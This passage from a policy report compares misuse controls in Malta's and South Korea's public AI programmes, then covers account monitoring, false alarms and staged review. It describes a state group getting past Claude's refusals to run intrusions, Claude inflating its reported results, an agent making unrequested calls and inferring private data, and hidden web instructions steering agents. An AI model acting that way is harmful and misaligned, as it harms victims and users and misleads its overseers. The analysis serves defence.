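An eligibility check could still help against misuse indirectly if it gave OpenAI a verified name to attach to a ban, but this does not seem to happen. According to Zheng, people log in with their e-ID at the start, on the government's site, and do not do so again on ChatGPT's. Under OpenAI's general instructions, people with a promotional code follow a link and then log in to a ChatGPT account or create one. That account could be several years old and use a different email address from the one that received the code.

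The government and OpenAI therefore learn different things about the same person. The programme receives the e-ID details, the profile and the exam results, and knows where it sent the code. Seychell, the programme's principal investigator, adds in *The philosophy behind Malta's national AI literacy programme* that every learner gets an anonymous skills profile, and that the government can use the combined data to decide where to invest. No published description of the programme includes government access to anyone's chats.

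OpenAI sees the chats and account details, and presumably recognises the code as one of Malta's. It may know less about these users than about ordinary subscribers, who leave a payment record. Its general terms let users skip the checkout page for some promotions but require a payment card for others, even when the first months are free.

The police might still be able to trace a ChatGPT account to a name with two legal requests, if MDIA has kept a list of who received each code and OpenAI has kept a list of which account redeemed it. It is not publicly known whether both lists exist. Some users may also behave better because they assume that logging in with a government identity tells OpenAI who they are.

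Because the e-ID login isn't linked to the ChatGPT account, people could resell their codes. Someone with no interest in AI could take the two-hour course and sell the code for $120, half its list value, earning $60 an hour. MDIA prohibits selling, giving away or transferring the subscription, the code or the account's login details, and OpenAI also prohibits selling codes. But these rules are hard to enforce if nobody checks who redeems the code. Requiring a second e-ID login at redemption would make resale harder but sacrifice some privacy, because it would link the user's legal identity to the account that holds their conversations.

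Malta could also use the codes to strengthen bans without giving OpenAI any names. OpenAI would report the code behind each account it closed for serious misuse, and MDIA would refuse that person any future free Plus subscription. The penalty would be small, since the person could still open a basic free account or buy Plus for $20 a month. MDIA would learn that OpenAI had accused a particular resident of misuse, so the resident would need a way to appeal.

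### What the course teaches about misuse

Schembri told parliament in July that completing the courses gives people a level of understanding that "enables the safe use of AI", according to BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete 'AI for Everyone' programme since its launch*. This mostly concerns the safety of users and of people whose information they handle. The BusinessNow.mt reporter came across repeated warnings not to enter ID card numbers, private medical data or confidential material from work. Seychell writes that questions about bias, privacy and misinformation run through the whole course, and that it tells people in a personal crisis to find a human. The Next Web credits the course with addressing "misuse risk", by which it means the risk that people might use AI without understanding its limitations.

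These lessons could prevent harm. A clinic receptionist who has taken the course may hesitate to paste patients' records into a chatbot, and a pupil may check whether a quotation is real. But the lessons do little about people who intend harm. Seychell says that the programme "does not judge users on how they use AI" and instead encourages them to take responsibility for whatever they send. A fraudster can easily pass a multiple-choice quiz on responsible use, and the course would also teach them to write better prompts. It is unreasonable to expect a two-hour introduction to detect such people, and its designers have not claimed that it does.

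### Who misses out

People without an active e-ID account cannot log in. The Government of Malta's e-ID *Terms and Conditions of Use* tie the account to an identity card or residence permit, so tourists, undocumented migrants and new arrivals waiting for a permit probably cannot take part. Children under 14 are also ineligible.

The course excludes others in practice. About 18,000 of the 50,000 applicants had not finished it by November, though some may still do so. Seychell acknowledges that the programme has little useful data on people who stop halfway and almost none on those who never start. Those who never start probably include many people who find a two-step login or an online exam difficult, and they may most need an introduction to AI. Expatax cites a Eurostat figure that 46.5% of Maltese residents had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with an EU average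 of 32.7%, so many of the free subscriptions have probably gone to people who already used a chatbot.

Anyone who misses out can still use the free version of ChatGPT or pay for Plus, so the login only determines who gets the subsidy. This is the main reason Malta's programme conflicts so little with the controls on misuse. OpenAI was already selling the same product to the public, and its terms of service, including its right to close an account on suspicion of misuse, also apply to people who redeem a promotional code. The programme probably adds some users who would not have paid, but someone who wanted ChatGPT Plus for a harmful purpose could already have bought it for $20.

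For the same reason, Malta would gain little by turning the e-ID check into a misuse screen. A rejected applicant would lose a discount but still use the same model. A screen can reduce misuse only if it controls access to something people cannot easily get elsewhere.

### The British idea

Mitchell (2025), in *Minister discussed £2bn deal to give ChatGPT Plus to all UK residents*, relays a Guardian report that Sam Altman and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had discussed a much larger version of the scheme a year earlier, covering the whole country. The deal would have cost up to £2 billion, and Kyle reportedly never took it very seriously. A government spokesman said "We don't recognise these claims", and nothing came of it.

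£2 billion is about £29 for each of Britain's roughly 69 million residents. That was roughly $39 at the exchange rate of the time, or a sixth of the $240 list price for a year. If the sum was meant to cover one year, OpenAI was either offering a very large discount or expecting most people not to take up the offer. £2 billion would have paid for about 11 million subscriptions at the list price. If only 5.6% of British residents had claimed one, as in Malta so far, the bill at that price would have been about £690 million. Requiring a login and a course can therefore save a government a lot of money, partly because it deters people from signing up.

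The way a government pays also affects how much it needs to know about users. If Malta pays for each subscription, which is likely but unconfirmed, every duplicate claim costs it money, so a strict login makes sense. Under a flat national fee, duplicates would cost the government nothing. OpenAI could then switch on Plus for every account that appeared to be in Britain, without asking for a name, and accept that some foreigners would disguise their location to get it. That would be simpler and more private, and nobody would miss out for lack of identity documents. But OpenAI would lose many of the payment records that help it keep banned users out.

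## South Korea's free AI service for everyone

South Korea is paying Korean companies to build free AI services, whereas Malta buys its residents a foreign company's chatbot. The South Korean programme, AI for All, is due to launch on 15 December 2026. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), an article on the government's website, says the original plan was to let anyone in the country use it free and without limits. The plan made no promises about how capable the model would be or whether people could use it anonymously. The science ministry wanted to narrow the gap between people who use AI and people who don't, and to reduce dependence on foreign services that can raise their prices or shut down.

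### Three operators and many models

In August the ministry picked three consortia from six applicants. The phone companies SK Telecom and KT lead one each, and Kakao, which runs the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third. The consortia share 512 Nvidia B200 AI processors this year, and from 2027 the government will pay part of the running costs, as Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. The president's policy chief said in July that the government would bear the early risk and withdraw once the market could sustain itself, as Choi Ki-chang (2026) reported in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장*.

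At least 50% of each service's model usage must come from qualifying Korean models, and at least another 30% from models made by other Korean companies, according to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026). That would leave up to 20% for other models, possibly including foreign ones, though all the models the consortia have named are Korean. SK Telecom will mainly use its own A.X K2, which has 688 billion weights, along with models from LG, Upstage and Motif Technologies.

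The quotas help smaller Korean developers but make refusals less consistent. If a service spreads requests over four models, one may refuse a dangerous question that another answers, and a user can keep asking until a more permissive model replies. Operators can reduce this problem by applying one output filter to all their models. They would also have to share information about bans, because a user banned by Kakao could otherwise simply switch to KT.

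A closed beta test began on 16 October (Yoo, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*). It was still running on 1 December, when the ministry also had a red team attacking the system to find its weaknesses (Kim, 2026, *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*). The next day, the ministry confirmed the launch date and said the companies were doing their final reviews (The Korea Herald, 2026, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*). Neither the ministry nor the companies had published test results by early December.

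### Almost as good as a paid service

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet on 1 December that the technology would be almost 90% as good as paid services from some foreign companies, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Kim reports Bae's figure as more than 90% and adds that the ministry first aimed only to match foreign services' free versions.

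It is unclear what the percentage measures, and a small gap on short questions can become a large one on long tasks. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps in a row. A leading model that completes each step with 99% probability would finish the whole attack 82% of the time. A model 90% as reliable at each step would score 89% on a test of single steps but finish the attack only about 10% of the time.

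The gap to the real frontier is probably larger than Bae's figure suggests, because AI companies keep some of their strongest models out of ordinary paid plans. AI for All therefore seems to offer everyone a good model that falls short of the frontier. It probably gives a skilled attacker little extra help, since Koreans can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and SK Telecom, LG and Upstage have published the weights of earlier models.

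Fraud may be an exception. The operators are tuning their services to the Korean language and Korean institutions, which would help pensioners fill out tax forms but would also help swindlers impersonate the tax office. The service could also become more capable without any new decision about safety. The quotas tie it to the progress of Korean developers, so if they catch up with the leading American companies, everyone in the country will get a frontier model with no usage limit. The ministry could prepare by deciding now which capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, it would withhold from the general service.

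### How many people 512 processors can serve

In July the Korea Times estimated how many people the hardware could serve (Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*). At the time, the ministry expected two or three operators, and the newspaper assumed each would have 256 processors. In Nvidia's benchmark, one B200 processor produces about 10,000 tokens a second with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, one processor can serve 200 people at once, and 256 can serve about 51,000.

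Most people use a chatbot for only a small part of the day, so the number of daily users can be much higher than the 51,200 who can receive answers at once. Producing four 500-token answers a day for one person takes 40 seconds. If use were spread evenly over the day's 86,400 seconds, one person in 2,160 would be receiving an answer at any moment. Nam assumes that peak demand is six times the average, which makes it one in 360. Multiplying 360 by 51,200 gives 18.4 million daily users.

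The three operators actually share 512 processors, so the total on the same assumptions is 36.9 million. That exceeds the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI by the government's estimate. But the total falls in proportion as each person uses more tokens:

| Daily use per person | Tokens | Daily users, 256 processors | Daily users, 512 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four 500-token answers | 2,000 | 18.4 million | 36.9 million |
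| Four 2,000-token answers | 8,000 | 4.6 million | 9.2 million |
| Twenty 1,000-token answers | 20,000 | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |
| One agent task | 100,000 | 370,000 | 740,000 |

The last row is a hypothetical but modest example of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as comparing trains, filling in a form and checking the result. The agent generates new text at each step, so one instruction from the user can consume as much as 200 short answers do.

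Larger models also reduce capacity. A.X K2 has almost ten times as many weights as the model in the benchmark. If its speed fell in proportion, 512 processors could serve only about 3.8 million people a day, even if each person got only four short answers. The actual slowdown may be smaller, because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. The operators must also add their own hardware to the government's processors.

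Early demand may be well within these numbers. Kakao is aiming for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027, according to *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026). A shortage is more likely to come from agents, or from heavy users who move their work from paid services.

### What unlimited use does to safety

Companies usually limit messages to save money, but the limits also restrain bulk misuse. A script that runs one account nonstop at 50 tokens a second generates 4.3 million tokens a day, as much as 2,160 people in the first row of the table. If each account could get only thirty 500-token answers a day, the script's owner would need 288 accounts to produce the same output. With $5 accounts and 50% monthly detection, as in the earlier example, replacing accounts would cost $720 a month with the limit and $2.50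 without it.

A limit also reduces the harm an account can do before anyone notices. Over two days before a ban, an unlimited account can send hundreds of times as many scam messages as a limited one. But limits do little against someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions.

The operators could limit scripts and still keep the promise to people. Someone who sends a request every minute for 16 hours makes 960 requests, so a limit of 1,000 short answers a day would affect almost no human user but would cut the script's output by 88%. The operators could also limit how many conversations an account runs at once. Agents will make such limits harder to set, since a single instruction from an honest person may lead to hundreds of requests. If the operators set no limit, overcrowding will slow the service for everyone.

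### Phone numbers, accounts and verified identity

People will reach the three services in different ways. SK Telecom's users can call or text a set number without installing an app, which should help older people. Kakao's service runs inside KakaoTalk, and KT's will be available through an app, a website, its television service and the search portal Daum, according to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (Choi and Yoon, 2026). KakaoTalk has 49 million users, according to *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동* (Park, 2026). South Korea has about 52 million people.

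As far as the companies have described them, none of these routes requires a new identity check for an ordinary question, but most will reveal something about the user. A mobile call normally carries the caller's number, and phone companies check customers' identity, now sometimes with a face scan, before selling a contract. KakaoTalk accounts usually require a phone number too. A television identifies the household that pays the bill, but not the family member who asked the question.

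SK Telecom therefore has a much stronger link to its own subscribers than OpenAI has to the Maltese residents who redeem a code. It could in principle ban a subscriber, not just an account. That would work badly for shared phones, and it could be cruel if the chatbot ban also affected a person's phone service. The July announcement promised access to anyone in the country, but visitors and people without a phone contract may be harder to identify.

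Users more clearly need to verify their identity when they request official documents. SK Telecom plans to connect its service to the government's online portal and to PASS, an identity app run by the phone companies, so that people can obtain 83 kinds of certificate. Many users may never need one. *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야* (Lee Gu-soon, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, in which 68.5% wanted to search for information or ask questions and 38.6% wanted help finding or applying for public services. The operators could serve most of the first group without knowing their names.

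### The real-name rule of 2007

South Korea has already tried to improve behaviour online by requiring identification. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. People typically entered their name and resident registration number, a permanent number that the state gives each citizen, and could then post under a nickname. The rule first covered portals with more than 300,000 daily visitors and news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered both thresholds to 100,000.

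The effect on abuse was small. According to the Korea Communications Commission, then the regulator, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, a drop of about one in fifteen, and other causes may explain some of it. Daegon Cho found a clearer effect in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011), which compared posts on a leading discussion forum before and after the rule. Swearing and other uninhibited behaviour decreased, especially among the heaviest users, while participation fell only temporarily. Identification seems to have restrained some frequent posters who had something to lose, but it did not make abuse rare.

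The rule also required websites to hold sensitive data. They had to keep verification records until six months after a post came down, or indefinitely if nobody deleted it. In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, a subsidiary of SK Telecom that ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Korean websites also collected registration numbers for other purposes, so the rule was not the only reason they had them.

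In August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule, holding that its benefits were too small to justify limiting anonymous speech and people's control over their own data. Illegal posts had not fallen significantly, and users had moved to foreign sites that the rule did not reach. In 2009, for example, Google had disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than verify users, but users could still post by choosing another country in their settings. The Court also noted that foreigners without a registration number could not post, and that the stored data might leak. There were less intrusive options, since the authorities could trace offenders through internet addresses, and victims could ask for posts to be removed or sue for damages.

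Some of this reasoning would apply to a law that required a verified name for every chatbot conversation. Users who objected could switch to a foreign chatbot, and fraudsters would probably be among the first to do so. But the comparison is imperfect because victims and moderators can find a public comment without knowing who wrote it, whereas only the provider sees a private request for malware. AI for All is also optional, while the old rule applied to nearly every large Korean forum. An identity check would be easier to justify for issuing a certificate or making a payment than for asking about a recipe.

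### Records and the data dividend

AI for All will produce far more revealing records than a comment section. It will detect users' locations to suggest relevant services. President Lee Jae Myung wants the data to stay under Korean control, and at the cabinet meeting he proposed a "data dividend" for people who share records of how they use AI, according to AsiaOne. Bae suggested paying them in reward points.

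Two weeks before the launch, Lee also objected to making the service free, which was the programme's best-known promise. Choi Ki-chang (2026) reported in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* that Lee thinks people undervalue free things, so they should pay something even if they get it back. Refunds might come as local currency, a voucher for shops in the user's area. Lee's other idea was to give people AI coupons and let the three companies compete for them.

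These payment schemes would affect the controls on misuse. A refundable fee would create a payment record, which would hinder banned users, but it would exclude people who have no means of payment. Coupons would require a register to prevent double claims. The data dividend could cause the most trouble, because Lee wants frequent users to get more. If each 500-token answer earned its user one US cent, the script in the earlier example would make $86 a day from a free, unlimited account. The operators would be paying for worthless data, and real misuse would be harder to spot among the fake conversations. A dividend would need a low ceiling per person and some proof that each account belonged to a different person.

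Voluntary sharing also can't replace monitoring for misuse, because someone planning a fraud will decline to share. The operators would need separate security logs for all users, with stricter access rules and shorter storage than the records people agree to sell. In 2025 hackers stole the SIM data of more than 23 million SK Telecom subscribers, so leaks remained a risk after the real-name rule ended.

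The ministry is considering letting users see or obtain their own usage history so that they can prove the AI harmed them, according to Seo (2026), in *[단독] 정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진⋯이용내역 공개하는 쪽으로*. It also wants the terms of use to make the companies accept and investigate complaints and handle compensation. An opposition politician had asked who would be responsible if the AI misinformed a pensioner about claiming a basic pension, given that each service involves several companies and models. South Korea's privacy regulator has separately told generative AI services to disclose whether they train models on what users type and how users can refuse, as Choi Hyo-gyeong (2026) notes in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야*.

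Officials have said much more about how the service might harm its users than about how users might use it to harm others. They have not publicly settled when the police may see a conversation, what will get a user banned, or where a banned user can appeal. A service with millions of users will need these rules within weeks of opening.

### From answering to acting

The launch version is mainly a chatbot, although The Korea Herald reports that it will include some agent functions connected to government systems. From 2027 the ministry wants everyone to have an agent that can, for example, book train tickets and point out benefits they could claim. Because deployment is staged by function, everyone waits the same time for the riskier features, and the ministry can learn from the chatbot first without selecting a privileged group or checking anyone's employer.

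Park Yun-kyu, who heads the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which is working with the three consortia on safeguards, admitted on 26 November that the agency had not given much weight to problems with agents when it first designed the programme. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'모두의 AI'도 에이전트 부작용 대비…NIPA "안전조치 강화*, connects his remark to Pickle, an AI agent recently popular in South Korea. Users had reported that it phoned a hospital to make an appointment nobody had requested, and that it inferred private information about their families from connected data. Park now expects the companies to strengthen their protections, and NIPA says the three consortia are sharing plans on privacy, security and guardrails.

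All three Korean mobile carriers restrict AI agents from dealing with their customer service centres on a customer's behalf, partly because of identity checks. Yet SK Telecom, one of the three, is developing an agent that would phone shops and government offices for its users. A tax office has good reason to hesitate, as the carriers do, before accepting calls from an agent on someone's behalf.

SK Telecom has also said that its AI will handle authentication, applications and payments for the user. Authentication normally shows that the right person is present and agrees to something. If the agent can complete it alone, a thief with an unlocked phone could order identity certificates and perhaps use them to open accounts elsewhere. A malicious web page could do something similar by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. As a precaution, SK Telecom could let the agent prepare each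 application but require the person to confirm it in PASS, on a screen that shows which document will go to whom. This would add a few seconds per certificate and hardly weaken the guarantee of access.

An industry source told Lee Gu-soon that government agencies have no common standard for how far privately built AI may reach into public data and administrative systems, and agencies say they cannot open personal records to companies wholesale. Experts also want the government to settle who is liable when an agent files the wrong application or a hacker gets in. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy regulator, argued in September that consenting once is not enough for agents, and that organisations must keep checking, and be able to prove, that an agent stays within its authority. AI for All could do this by limiting each permission to one agency and one task and having it expire, so that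 an agent allowed to look up a pension today cannot read medical records next month.

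## Misuse caught by monitoring AI accounts

Neither Malta nor South Korea screens people for bad intentions before letting them use AI. Both programmes therefore depend on models refusing harmful requests and on operators noticing misuse after it has begun. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the fullest public account of a company noticing serious misuse, describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to break into other organisations' computers.

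### The 2025 espionage campaign

The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got around Claude's refusals. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving permission.

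Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude itself hindered the hackers by often exaggerating its results. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its claims.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity went on for so long. At the campaign's peak, the group's software sent thousands of requests, several per second. In the ten days after detection, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers (programs that sort harmful activity from harmless) and began building a system to detect automated attacks earlier.

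The bans came too late for the organisations the group had already entered. They also ended only the group's use of Claude, and there were signs that it had given other teams access to victims' networks. The warnings may therefore have helped more than the bans, since victims who know about intruders can lock them out. Anthropic did not disclose when the group started or how many accounts it used, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly the monitoring caught the group.

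A usage limit would have hindered the group sooner. At two requests a second, an account limited to 1,000 answers a day, as suggested above for South Korea, would reach its limit in a little over eight minutes, and the group would need 173 accounts to keep up that pace all day. That request rate is also better evidence of misuse on a free public chatbot than on a service for programmers, many of whom run agents that send requests just as fast.

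### What an identity check would have changed

Anthropic found the group through its behaviour and did not need to know anyone's name. A know-your-customer (KYC) check at sign-up would probably not have kept the group out, because a state can issue real documents in false names or pay people to lend theirs. North Korea has placed IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen and borrowed identities, and employers usually vet applicants much more closely than websites vet new users. Some state-linked groups also register and rotate AI accounts in bulk, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), so losing one account does little to disrupt them.

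KYC might still have helped the investigation. If two accounts used the same passport or face, Anthropic could have found the second as soon as it caught the first. KYC would also have made a banned account harder to replace, but both benefits depend on monitoring to catch an account first.

A know-your-customer (KYC) check can stop a banned lone amateur from opening a new account, because such a person usually has only one passport and doesn't know how to get another. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack. Requiring a verified identity would have made the second account much harder to open, although nobody can know whether losing ChatGPT would have changed what happened.

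KYC works best on amateurs, who also gain the most from AI. This is a good argument for KYC, but some amateurs can get around it by stealing other people's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and ran the operation for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. If Anthropic had verified the identity behind each key, it would have had the names of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals obtained verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces despite those companies' identity checks.

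Whether KYC checks stop an attacker depends on whether the attacker can steal, buy or forge an identity. States nearly always can, professional criminals often can, and most people with a grudge can't. A provider can't easily tell from behaviour which kind of attacker it is dealing with. Anthropic no longer treats a sophisticated attack as a reliable sign of a sophisticated attacker, and two undergraduates were among the operators of one espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations.

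### Two influence campaigns and their reach

Monitoring also catches propagandists. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. An identity check would have been harder to pass than a block on Russian internet addresses. However, the operators had already recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and the operators might have persuaded one of them to open an account.

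The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In one, they described posing as an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish outlet then reported it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament later suggested barring people who expressed support for Bandera. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), this appeared to be the widest-reaching influence operation OpenAI had found.

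The Iranian campaign used ChatGPT to polish articles credited to seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. ChatGPT also wrote the campaign's social media comments in batches, but they attracted few likes or replies.

The evidence on reach is somewhat unreliable, because the Russians took credit for events they had not caused, and an outlet's follower count does not measure how many people read an article. It still suggests that bulk text was the least effective part of both campaigns. The planted stories spread further, and they depended on an editor or a head teacher believing a false identity. AI seems to have added more to the Iranian campaign than to the Russian one, where people did most of the work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told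 NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish.

Linvill also thought that using AI as a shortcut had helped get the Russians caught, since they had in effect described their secret operation to a company looking for such operations. In August, *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) covered an earlier case, in which posts written with ChatGPT led OpenAI to a much broader campaign around a fake think tank. OpenAI's models had not generated the content of the think tank's website. Monitoring can therefore expose work done without AI if someone in the operation uses a monitored account.

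### What the threat reports miss

Companies can publish only the misuse they catch, so their threat reports probably overrepresent careless attackers. The companies also choose which cases to describe. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable ones, not typical ones, so counting them wouldn't show how common misuse is or who commits it.

The same bias makes it hard to interpret a lack of detected misuse. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). The safeguards on those models may have worked, attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

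Each company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of groups that appeared to use several companies' models, including one that had ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator. Anthropic could see what the Chinese group did with Claude but not whether it used other models. An operator of a universal service would have the same problem, and a group that splits its work between a national chatbot and a foreign one may look harmless to both operators.

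Investigators can find some of the cases that account monitoring misses by starting from the victims or the attackers' servers. In November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish with no human involved (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The published evidence came from the attackers' code and from victims' data on a server the attackers used. The data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The attackers combined frontier models with models on their own machines, where nobody else can monitor their use. In May, Google had found criminals with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. It concluded from the style of the code that an AI model had helped, but did not think the model was its own Gemini.

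Attacks discovered through victims' computers could show how much a company's monitoring misses. Suppose investigators find 20 such attacks that used the company's model, and the company had already flagged 12 of them. Its monitoring would then have caught about 60% of attacks of that kind. The estimate would be rough because victims also overlook the most careful attackers, but it would be more informative than another list of attacks the company caught. A government that pays for a universal service could require the operator to produce this estimate every year.

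### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Serious misuse is so rare that even a very accurate monitoring system mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million users and 1 in 100,000, or 100 people, is a serious misuser. The system detects 90% of misusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It then flags 90 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are misusers.

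Catching more misusers would hardly change this. Even if the system caught all 100, it would still flag 100 innocent people for each of them. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% but caught only 60% of misusers, the system would flag about 17 innocent people per misuser caught, but it would miss 30 more misusers. That may be acceptable if they are spammers, but not if they are trying to make a nerve agent.

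Guaranteeing access tends to increase the number of false alarms for each misuser caught. Most people who want to misuse AI already have an account, while a universal programme mainly brings in pensioners, pupils and others who had not signed up. If another 10 million people join and 10 of them are misusers, false alarms double to about 20,000, but the system catches only 9 more misusers. This ratio rises from about 110 to about 200. In Malta's small programme, the system would flag about 32 of the 32,000 people who have finished the course, and probably none of them would be misusers.

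False alarms fall disproportionately on certain groups of honest users. Crime novelists, nurses who ask about overdoses and computer security students are much more likely than average to trigger them, month after month. If the provider bans people automatically, it will repeatedly exclude these groups from a service meant for everyone.

### Stored conversations and reports to the police

Monitoring requires a provider to keep conversations for some time, because a pattern that develops over weeks can't be seen in one day's records. The Chinese group's campaigns ran over several days, and Anthropic needed ten more to trace them. If Anthropic had deleted every conversation after 24 hours, it would have lost much of the evidence before anyone looked for it. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers had flagged them as violations. If the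 base rates are similar to those in the example, most of those conversations may well belong to innocent people.

Stored conversations can also be used for other purposes. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. The order applied to new chats for about four months and affected people who had no part in the dispute, such as users who had deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce. A provider can reduce this risk by storing less data, but it will then detect less misuse.

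The most serious consequence of being wrongly flagged is being reported to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers look at conversations in which users appear to be planning to hurt others, and that it may inform the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. That is hard to judge. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff considered reporting the account in 2025 but saw no credible or imminent plan, and the company loosened its criteria for reporting after the killings. Looser criteria may prevent a future attack, but the police will also visit the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. If the provider in the example reported everyone it flagged, the police would receive about 10,000 reports on innocent people and would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

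### Staged review and analysis of patterns

Providers can clear most innocent people by investigating in stages. Software flags an account, a reviewer reads only the flagged passages, and an investigator examines the whole account only if the reviewer is still worried. Nobody loses access before the last stage unless the danger is urgent. The table continues the 10-million-user example, assuming that the reviewer clears 98% of innocent people and refers 90% of misusers to the investigator, who then clears 95% of the remaining innocent people and identifies 95% of the remaining misusers.

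| Stage | Innocent people still under suspicion | Misusers still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the account | 10,000 | 90 |
| Reviewer reads flagged passages | 200 | 81 |
| Investigator examines the account | 10 | 77 |

The provider acts against 10 innocent people and 77 misusers. If each review takes five minutes and each investigation three hours, the work totals about 1,700 hours. If the software produces this many flags every month, the provider needs eleven full-time staff, which a national service can afford.

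The later stages may clear fewer people than the table suggests, because a convincing scene about a poisoning may worry the reviewer for the same reason that it triggered the software. Staged review also loses some real misusers at each step, here 13 of the original 90, and is too slow to do much about an attack that is over in a few hours. 10,000 innocent people still have a stranger read part of their conversations, usually without finding out.

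Privacy-preserving analysis reduces that intrusion by letting staff study patterns without reading individual chats. Alex Tamkin and colleagues described Anthropic's version, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation without identifying details, and the software then groups similar summaries and gives each group a short description. Analysts see only the descriptions of groups above a minimum size, so they might learn that many people ask for help with tax forms but not who those people are.

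Clio uncovered a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. A check of single conversations would have missed it because none broke the rules on its own. Clio also revealed that Anthropic's other safety systems had sometimes flagged ordinary programming questions as hacking and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics as violence. Fixing such errors lowers the false-alarm rate, which is the biggest factor in how many innocent people a reviewer has to read about.

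This kind of analysis is much weaker against a lone attacker. If analysts see only groups of at least 100 accounts, one person planning a poisoning will be hidden in a larger group of chemistry questions or drop out of the results. To ban a spammer, the company also has to trace the pattern back to particular accounts, which ends the anonymity. Privacy therefore depends on rules about who may trace accounts and when. The operator writes those rules and can change them, so a state that offers a universal service would do better to set the minimum group size and the conditions for tracing accounts in law. South Korea could do this for AI for All without asking any user for a name.

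## Restricted access to models with strong hacking skills

Monitoring detects misuse only after it has begun, when an attacker may already be inside a victim's network. For models that are unusually good at hacking, AI companies therefore also vet users before giving them access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started with very different schemes. Anthropic gave access only to about 50 organisations it had chosen, whereas OpenAI let people who worked in security apply and prove their identity. By December the two schemes had become much more alike.

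### Claude Mythos Preview

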